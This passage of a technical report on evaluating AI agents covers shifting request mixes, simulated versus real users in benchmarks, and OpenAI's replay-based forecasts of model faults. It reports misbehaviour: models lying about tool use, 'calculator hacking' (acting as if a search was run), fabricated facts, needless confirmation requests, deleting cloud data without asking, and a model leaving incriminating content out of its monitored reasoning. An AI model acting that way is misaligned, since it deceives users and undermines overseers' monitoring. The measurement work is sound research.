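Sometimes the agent changes what users ask for. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The theory is about models that engineers retrain on new data, but a published success rate can have the same effect. Customers who hear that an agent settles almost every dispute may bring it disputes they would previously have taken to a person.

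Suppose the agent settles 98% of simple disputes and 70% of hard ones, and a tenth of disputes are hard. The shop measures a success rate of 95.2% and publishes it. Assume for simplicity that the share of hard disputes then becomes twice the amount by which the published rate exceeds 80%. It rises to about 30%, and the success rate falls to 89.5%. When the shop publishes that figure, customers bring fewer hard disputes and the rate recovers to 92.7%. If the shop keeps publishing new figures, they settle at about 91.5%, the only rate that is still accurate after customers react to it.

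Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. Repeated retraining reaches one if the model's influence on the data is small enough. If the shop's customers reacted twice as strongly, its figures would swing more widely each time. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that suitably adjusted retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong, as long as the data contain a stable signal. But his result concerns the direction in which a trained model settles, and a certificate depends on the level of a failure rate.

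Three recent studies of coding agents show that the tasks people give them can change within months:

- Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to Anthropic. Writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.
- Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied OpenAI's Codex. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026 the share was 70.2%. For requests worth eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.
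- At 500 companies that use the code editor Cursor, complex messages grew by 68% between July 2025 and March 2026 and simple ones by 22%, as Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. Developers first used better models for more of the same work and moved to harder tasks four to six weeks later.

The Codex figures probably overstate the change in the traffic mix, because they count users who sent at least one such request. If 1% of requests are that hard, about 10% of people who send ten requests will send a hard one, compared with 26% of people who send thirty, so heavier use alone could explain part of the rise. A model also estimated the hours, using a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. Cursor's figures show a smaller shift. If a fifth of messages had been complex at the start and the rest simple, about a quarter would have been complex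 at the end.

The delay at Cursor fits the idea that users learn what a new model can do and then ask for more. No comparison group kept the old models, so other explanations are possible, such as companies reorganizing their work. Users may also adapt in ways that make the traffic easier for the agent. Some developers told METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, that they chose different types of tasks when working with agents, to make use of the agents' strengths.

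Harder tasks don't necessarily lead to more failures. In Anthropic's data, success rates rose over the same seven months, but the models also improved, so we can't tell from the data how a fixed version would have done. How long a test suite's certification stays valid depends more on how fast the traffic changes than on the direction of the change. A suite that matched Claude Code traffic in October 2025 would have had far too many bug fixes by April.

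Users may also supervise an agent less as they get used to it. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy. If the certified failure rate counts only mistakes the user doesn't catch, it could rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes.

### Certifying every kind of request

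One way to protect a certificate against changes in the mix of requests is to certify each class separately. If the failure rate is below 2.5% in every class, it is below 2.5% on every mix of those classes, even one made up entirely of the class the agent handles worst. This also protects people with rare requests, since failures on those requests barely affect an overall rate.

Each class needs 119 clean tests, so four classes need 476 and 20 classes need 2,380. The shop doesn't have to raise the confidence level for each class if it certifies the agent only when every class passes, because a single class with a failure rate of 2.5% or more would block the certificate at least 95% of the time.

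For a suite with equal numbers of tests from four classes, the bound on M gives almost the same result. Each class makes up 25% of the tests and at most 100% of production, so M is at most 4, and 478 clean tests are enough for any production mix.

Few companies will ever have customers who all bring the agent's worst kind of request, and insisting on protection against that case could keep a useful agent out of service. A company can choose a smaller M, which gives less protection but requires fewer tests. The table shows how many clean tests the company needs for the 2.5% claim and how likely two good agents are to pass. The agents' failure rates are for the test mix.

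| Largest increase in any case's frequency (M) | Clean tests needed | Agent failing 0.1% of tests passes | Agent failing 1% of tests passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 119 | 89% | 30% |
| 2 | 239 | 79% | 9% |
| 4 | 478 | 62% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1,197 | 30% | under 0.1% |

For a shop with a stable business, an M of 2 seems a reasonable compromise. A new product whose users are still discovering what it can do needs a larger M or frequent retesting. The chosen M can also serve as one of the change limits that Zhao wants in a certificate. Every week, the shop would sort a sample of conversations into classes and retest the agent if any class's share of the sample was more than double its share of the tests. Sorting conversations takes much less work than grading them, though it can miss changes within a class.

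## Simulated users compared with real users

The shop could match its traffic mix exactly, run 119 tests in every class without a failure and still underestimate its failure rate, because the customers in such tests are usually language models, which can be easier to deal with than people. In 2026 two research groups measured this effect by replacing τ-bench's simulated users with people while keeping the agent, the tasks and the marking program the same.

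### Eighteen shopping tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level. They then removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the nine participant groups had about 40 people. Each participant played the customer in four of the 18 tasks, typing to the same GPT-4o agent.

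They define the calibration error as

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, a rate that is ten points too high at one level doesn't cancel one that is ten points too low at another.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50.0% with simulated users. These rates differ by about 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the three tasks that the agent had never completed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants. On the tasks it had completed in three out of five runs with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with participants.

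### Noise in the difficulty levels

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time, it has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs. The task would then be placed in the 0% level, and people who behaved exactly like the simulated users would appear to do 30 points better. Luck can only make the simulated rate too low at the bottom level and too high at the top level.

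Suppose the true success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with k successes in five runs then has an average true rate of (k + 1)/7:

| Successes in five runs | Simulated rate | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The two columns of rates differ by 8.6 points on average, so even a perfect simulated user would have a calibration error of about that size. With only three tasks per level, chance differences between the tasks raise that error to roughly 11 points. Much of the 15.1-point error could therefore come from the study's design. The design would account for less of it if, on most tasks, the agent either passes nearly every time or fails nearly every time.

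The result of a second experiment also looks like noise. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, and 11 changed level. They conclude that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if the true rates are evenly spread, about 11 tasks would change level in a rerun even with the original prompt. Keeping the levels and measuring the simulated rates in fresh runs would remove most of this problem.

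The noise also bears on the conclusion that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. If the six levels have equal weight, the published figures imply that simulated users understated success only at the 0% level and overstated it at the other five. At the 0% level, chance errors can only understate success. Noise would explain a success rate of about 14% among real users there, but they achieved 30.8%, so some of the understatement may be real, although the evidence for it comes from only three tasks.

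### Differences between groups of users

The noisy levels matter much less for comparisons between groups of people, since every group worked on the same 18 tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 8 percentage points among people under 35, 12 among those aged 35 to 54, and 19 among those 55 and older, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in the oldest group. Seshadri and colleagues kept only White participants for the first dialect and Black participants for the second, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups.

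Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. No single simulated user could fit both groups, because their success rates were 50.6% and 39.4%, and any one rate would miss these by at least 5.6 points on average. A company that knows what share of its customers speak each dialect could weight the two rates accordingly, but it would first need a separate rate for each group.

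Simulated users may not supply those rates. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a local name and city, which reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 points for Kenyans and barely changed it for Nigerians. They sorted the tasks into new levels each time, so noise may explain some of these changes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Chen in which simulated customers differed less between groups than real customers do.

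### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues covered all 165 retail and airline tasks with 451 participants in the United States. Three separate groups of people each went through the whole set, with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers, and scored each model on the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The six parts are

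- D1, communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- D2, how much information the user gives and how early
- D3, how often the user asks for clarification or sounds unsure
- D4, signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach
- ECE, the calibration error, written as a fraction
- Eval, how closely the model's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers

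D1 to D4 each average several features. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48 out of 100.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way. The table gives selected results, with calibration errors in percentage points.

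| Who plays the customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

The calibration error between groups of people was 8.1 points, which is a practical lower limit for the error of a simulated user. Chance alone could produce an error of this size. If the tasks were split evenly across the study's five difficulty levels, each group would have 33 conversations per level, and two groups of identical people would typically differ by about 9 points at each level. An error of 9 or 10 points for a simulated user is therefore close to the lowest this study could detect. Seshadri and colleagues do not report the error between groups of people, which makes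 their figure of 15.1 harder to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues also set each task's difficulty by averaging over all the simulated users, which greatly reduces the noise from sorting. GPT-4o's error is 9.6 points in their study and 15.1 in the other. This difference is consistent with noise having inflated the larger figure, although the agent, tasks and participants also differed.

The index combines qualities that don't always occur together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human floor on calibration but had one of the lowest overall scores because it didn't talk like a customer. An engineer who just wants to forecast a success rate should look only at the calibration error.

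### The size of the inflation

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, succeeding in 77.8% of conversations with the most favourable one.

Most models inflated the success rate by less. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the overall success rates, so the inflation was at most about 8 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 with GPT-4o.

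In *MIMESIS*, a later study from Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. Their agent, built on GPT-5.5, had success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with three recent models as customers and 63.6% with people. They probably reused the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected with GPT-5.2, since the 63.6% figure and the reference scores for human behaviour match those in the earlier study. If so, part of the gap of 19 to 21 points reflects the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, and 14 points remains the best-supported figure for the upper end.

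Both studies with human users suggest that simulated users inflate agents' success rates on average, by somewhere between 5 and 14 points for the models that people commonly use to simulate customers. The studies agree more than their summaries imply. Seshadri and colleagues emphasize errors in both directions, but their simulated users also raised the overall success rate by about 5 points.

The gap between results with simulated and real users depends heavily on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with the same GPT-4o agent and four models as the customer, the success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 points. They note that newer models may have seen the tasks during training. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested seven models as the customer with GPT-5.5 as the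 agent and found a wider range, from 64.4% to 79.6% average success over 375 tasks. The shop's agent B leads agent A by 5.4 points on the production mix, so testing the two with different simulated users could easily reverse their order.

### What makes simulated users easier

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents. Simulated users are more cooperative and forthcoming than people, and they behave much like one another. About 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it was simulating a user. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

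There is only weak evidence that agents succeed more often when users give information early. Jain and Sandhu checked whether simulated users followed their instructions, which told them to wait until the agent asked for each detail. Giving details too early was by far the most common fault. Within the same domain and with the same simulated user, the agent's success rate was on average 4 points lower in conversations with this fault. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user gave details early.

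Simulated users' tendency to give in to the agent may matter more. *ARGUS* (2026) examined conversations in which the agent succeeded with standard simulated users. In 48.1% to 60.6% of them, the simulated user had broken a rule, for instance by revealing key information too soon or accepting any compromise when the agent struggled. The agent would have succeeded anyway in some of these conversations, so the percentages are an upper limit on the share of successes that depended on broken rules.

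Human error is another likely cause. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24%. With simulated users, the figures were 40% and 49%. Engineers who read only simulated failures would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it cope with customers who misunderstand, leave things out or do only part of what they intended.

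Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real users. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real users, and the calibration error grew from 18 points to 29.

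### Stronger and specially trained models

Models that are better assistants don't necessarily simulate customers better. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger OpenAI models generally scored higher on the index, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but other families showed no such pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored 7 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

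Newer models haven't closed the gap either. On a version of the index without the survey, Phan and colleagues score GPT-5.5 at 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 69.3, compared with 91.8 for people. They argue that companies train assistants to be helpful and explicit, while real users are often vague or impatient.

Researchers have therefore trained models to play users. Zhou and colleagues tested four of these models, which scored poorly on the index, between 46.9 and 67.2. Agents succeeded less often with them than with people, but the team attributes this to the models' trouble following a complicated script. When a simulated customer fails to ask for what the script specifies, the test becomes harder but not more realistic.

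In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in 2,000 tasks based on real chats. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on task, but only 10.2% of its conversations counted as natural. Earlier trained simulators sounded more natural but drifted from their goals. The researchers trained UserLM-2.0 with rewards for both staying on task and sounding natural. The training used a second model, which they repeatedly retrained to distinguish UserLM-2.0's messages from real ones. UserLM-2.0's conversations met both standards 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The study didn't test whether agents succeed as often with UserLM-2.0 as with people.

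Phan and colleagues tested their own simulator, a model with 9 billion parameters that they trained on human conversations, users' own accounts of why they wrote each message, and 13 awkward habits, such as declining to answer a clarifying question or adding requirements after the agent has made progress. Its calibration error was 6.9 points, below the human floor and far below GPT-5.5's 18.8. On the index without the survey, it scored 80.2, about the same as Osim-8B, a simulator from *OdysSim* (2026).

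This is the best calibration so far, but the match may be misleading. If the 63.6% comes from conversations with GPT-5.2, people would probably succeed more often with GPT-5.5, and a simulated user that brings GPT-5.5 down to 63.6% would be too difficult. Only new conversations between people and GPT-5.5 can settle this.

Making a simulated user sound more human can also move an agent's success rate further from its rate with real users. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several ways of giving models a personality, using 483 of the human conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer and no added personality, the gap between the two success rates was 9 points. The method that made conversations hardest to tell from real ones increased the gap to 22 points. The researchers' own method reduced the gap from 21 points to 12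 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini, and increased it from 21 to more than 30 with the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

*UXBench Pro* (2026) reports a similar split between wording and behaviour. Showing models examples of real messages made the wording of 11 of 12 models more like that of real users. On any given measure, only three of the ten models with complete results gave the assistant more realistic feedback.

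Tests with simulated users can also match the overall success rate of real users while failing in different conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller measured how often the simulated and human versions of the same conversation had the same outcome. Their best score was 0.62, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. Two people given the same task would also sometimes get different outcomes, but with a score this low, a simulated failure is weak evidence that a particular customer would have failed.

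### Paid participants and real customers

Every participant in both studies followed a script written for τ-bench, so the 45.2% and 63.6% are success rates with real people on the benchmark's mix of tasks, not on production traffic.

Participants playing customers also differ from real customers. A participant can misread the script and ask for the wrong exchange, which counts as a failure, while a real customer usually knows what they want. Such mistakes may explain some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blame on users. Real customers have their own money at stake, may arrive angry, and can close the window when they lose patience. It isn't clear whether the agent would do better or worse with them.

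Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which a participant played the role poorly or answered the survey carelessly. To check the filter, one researcher judged 51 conversations and would have kept six of the 15 that GPT-5 rejected. The filter may have removed some people who resemble the confused and careless customers a real shop has to serve.

Both studies also define success as passing the benchmark's marking program, but participants often disagreed with the program. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Simulated users can't replace people's judgments, because they are too generous in other ways. On a three-point scale for whether the agent seemed human-like, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher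 than people's.

Reweighting can't correct for simulated customers that are easier to serve than real ones, just as it can't correct for easy test cases. If simulated customers had raised agent A's success rate by ten points in every class, its reweighted score of 72.6% would correspond to 62.6% with real customers. The inflation probably varies between classes, so the shop would need to run some tests with real people in each class, starting with billing disputes and messages with several requests, which have the largest weights.

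Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither shows whether simulated users can identify the better of two agents. The ranking stays the same if cooperative simulated customers help both agents equally, but an agent that depends more on customers volunteering their order numbers could rank first in simulation and second with real customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check the ranking.

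## Replaying production conversations to forecast behaviour

A company with a live product can test a model on messages that real customers have already sent, instead of having a language model play the user. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, tests the company's unreleased models this way. The mix of requests also comes from real traffic rather than from a test author's choices. The method forecasts how often a new model's replies will show a particular fault, such as harassment or a false claim to have run a search, but not how often an agent will complete a task.

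### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix).
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles production.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
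4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of fault and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast, which they then freeze.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to calculate a mortgage payment, got an answer from GPT-5.2, and then asked for the payment at a higher interest rate. If the sample contains the second message, GPT-5.4 receives both questions and GPT-5.2's answer, and writes its own reply to the second question. One grader checks for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

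The forecast rate and the rate measured after release both depend on the same graders, so a close match doesn't prove that either rate is correct. A forecast could look perfect even if the grader missed half the cases both before and after release.

The study used ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, after filtering out Enterprise customers, Codex, conversations with attachments and some other traffic. It included about 200,000 conversations each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, or 1.3 million in all, from August 2025 to March 2026. These four releases allow three forecasts, because each forecast needs the previous model's conversations. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of fault, of which eleven concern harmful content and the other nine are mostly deceptive or unhelpful behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

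Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

### More common or less common

Before a launch, a company may mainly want to know whether each fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts, which come from production conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Such prompts exist for only nine of the 20 faults, and all nine are kinds of harmful content.

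Over the three releases, 13 of the 27 rates for these nine faults changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from the simulation had the right direction for 12 of those 13 changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for forecasts from the difficult prompts. For all 27 changes, including the smaller ones, the simulation forecasts were right 20 times and the difficult-prompt forecasts 16 times. Across all 20 faults, the simulation forecasts had the right direction for 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold.

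Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model produced disallowed extremist content on those prompts, so their results indicated neither a rise nor a fall, which the study counts as a miss. Excluding extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 directions right and the difficult prompts got 7. The simulation forecast 1.3 cases of extremist content per 100,000 replies each time, or two or three cases in 200,000, so it may have got all three extremism directions right by luck.

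The evidence still favours the simulation. In five of the 13 cases, the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that all five of these cases would favour the simulation would be one in 32.

### Forecasts of the rate itself

Across 60 forecasts covering 20 faults and three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would mean an actual rate of about 7 or 15.

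A high correlation is easy to get here because the most common faults are more than a hundred times as frequent as the rarest. Assuming that each rate will stay the same does almost as well as the simulation. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

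Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, and the data didn't support it (p = 0.66). They scored a forecast rate p against K flagged replies out of N with

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value means that if chance alone decided which method did better on each fault, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time.

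The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2 in production | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
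| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it predicted fabricated facts and calculator hacking poorly. Common faults have a large influence on the average score, and without fabricated facts the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast. A typing error in the registered analysis put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. With the error, p was 0.20.

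Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on faults whose rates changed a lot. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. This division favours the simulation, because the first group contains only faults for which the no-change forecast was wrong by at least 1.5-fold. It also can't be made before a release, because nobody knows then which rates will change that much.

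However, a no-change forecast cannot predict a jump. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, flagged hate content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 cases per 100,000. The simulation's forecast of 20.2 was too low but would have alerted OpenAI to a large rise.

The simulation's rate forecasts were also more accurate than those based on the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 faults (p = 0.047). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers converted results on the difficult prompts into production rates by fitting a separate line for each fault to data from just three earlier models. They also corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

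### Comparing two simulations

The direction forecasts compare one simulation with another, which removes any bias that affects both models equally. Comparing a simulated rate directly with last month's production rate can be misleading. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6 and the forecast was 36.5, so the predicted change was almost zero. GPT-5.2's production rate was 56.0, which suggests that the simulation tended to produce too few harassment flags. An engineer who compared the forecast with that production rate would wrongly conclude that the rate was predicted to fall by a third.

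The same idea can improve a rate forecast. The engineer multiplies the old model's production rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates:

forecast = old production rate × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model)

For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast was. Over the 27 published comparisons for harmful content, this combined forecast has a median error of about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for the no-change forecast and slightly more than that for the simulation alone. The gain is small, and for GPT-5.2 the no-change forecast was the most accurate of the three.

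### Old conversations and an imperfect environment

Once GPT-5.4 was in service, Williams and colleagues could separate the error due to old conversations from the error due to the simulated environment. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. With r(5.4→5.2) for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its production rate,

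r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

Only the prefixes change in the first bracket, so it measures prefix shift. The second bracket compares the same model on the same kind of conversation inside and outside the simulation, so it measures environment mismatch.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in production as forecast. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. Chance can't explain an error of that size, even though the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would be only three or four cases in 200,000 replies.

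Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from production, a difference they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may have been especially vulnerable because it depends on how the model uses a tool. A model can misuse a browser in a simulation only if the simulation provides the browser in the same way as production does, whereas a grader can judge hateful text wherever the model writes it.

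Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding a new kind of misaligned behaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind that OpenAI knows of in this traffic. The automated audit of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found it before release. But this is a single, fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

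For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new kind of fault. If the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, new kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. A fault that frequent would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations.

### Traffic mix and environment

Replaying recent traffic probably removes most of the problem of a mismatched traffic mix, so these errors don't show that the problem is minor in general. Both sets of prefixes came from the same product, a few months apart, and probably from many of the same users. A suite that someone writes by hand, or fills with difficult cases, differs much more from production traffic. GPT-5.5's harassment rates on OpenAI's difficult and representative conversations differed by a factor of about 300.

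A 2.5-fold error is still large enough to matter. In the shop example, agent A fails 13% of requests on the test mix and 27.4% on the production mix. That 2.1-fold difference is enough for the shop to choose the wrong agent.

Prefix shift could be much larger for a new product, or when an existing one gains new abilities. If OpenAI connected ChatGPT to people's bank accounts, users would start asking it to move money, and no old conversation would contain such a request. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method is robust to sudden changes in what a model can do. Their ChatGPT sample also excludes Codex, whose users moved to much longer tasks within months.

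Long agent tasks are also harder to replay because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, networks and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. The prefix also contains the old model's work, so the new model takes over a half-finished task in a state it might never have reached by itself.

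OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of this kind with 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redid the final turn of every task. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a difference too large to be chance.

The drop may overstate the improvement. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being in a test more often than Sol's. The sample contains only tasks whose files and conversation OpenAI could recover. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

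### Rates that change within one deployment

A model's rate of misbehaviour can change while the model is in service. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates for the earlier models, leaving out weeks with unusually few conversations. For the typical fault, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, but the faults with the most variation changed more between models.

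Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contains about 27,000 conversations a week. A fault that occurs 11 times in 100,000 replies would appear about three times in a typical week, but could easily appear once one week and five times the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in traffic aren't the only possible cause of the rest of the variation.

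If traffic changes from week to week, engineers should replay the newest conversations they have. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour using GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January, a period that includes the holidays. When the production window began on 12 March, even the newest of these conversations was about 40 days old. The researchers had chosen long windows to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but now think that the most recent traffic might have been better. They haven't yet published a direct comparison of forecasts from older and newer conversations.

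OpenAI can use a shorter window without shrinking its sample, because it can draw 200,000 conversations from a few days of traffic. A shop with 1,000 conversations a week would have to choose between recent data and a large enough sample. It could replay three months of conversations and weight the recent ones more heavily, although that would reduce the effective sample size.

### Replaying public conversations

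Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its logs, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team took 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply.

The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI traffic. Both tests used the same models and graders, so most of the extra error probably arises because the WildChat conversations are older and come from a different group of people. For each fault, the researchers also used WildChat to forecast which of two models would do better in production. These forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is useful to an outside auditor with no other data,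 but too low to settle a close comparison.

The graders used the model's private reasoning to detect deception, but outsiders usually can't see this reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, even though it wrote only the last reply in each conversation and nobody had selected the conversations for this fault.

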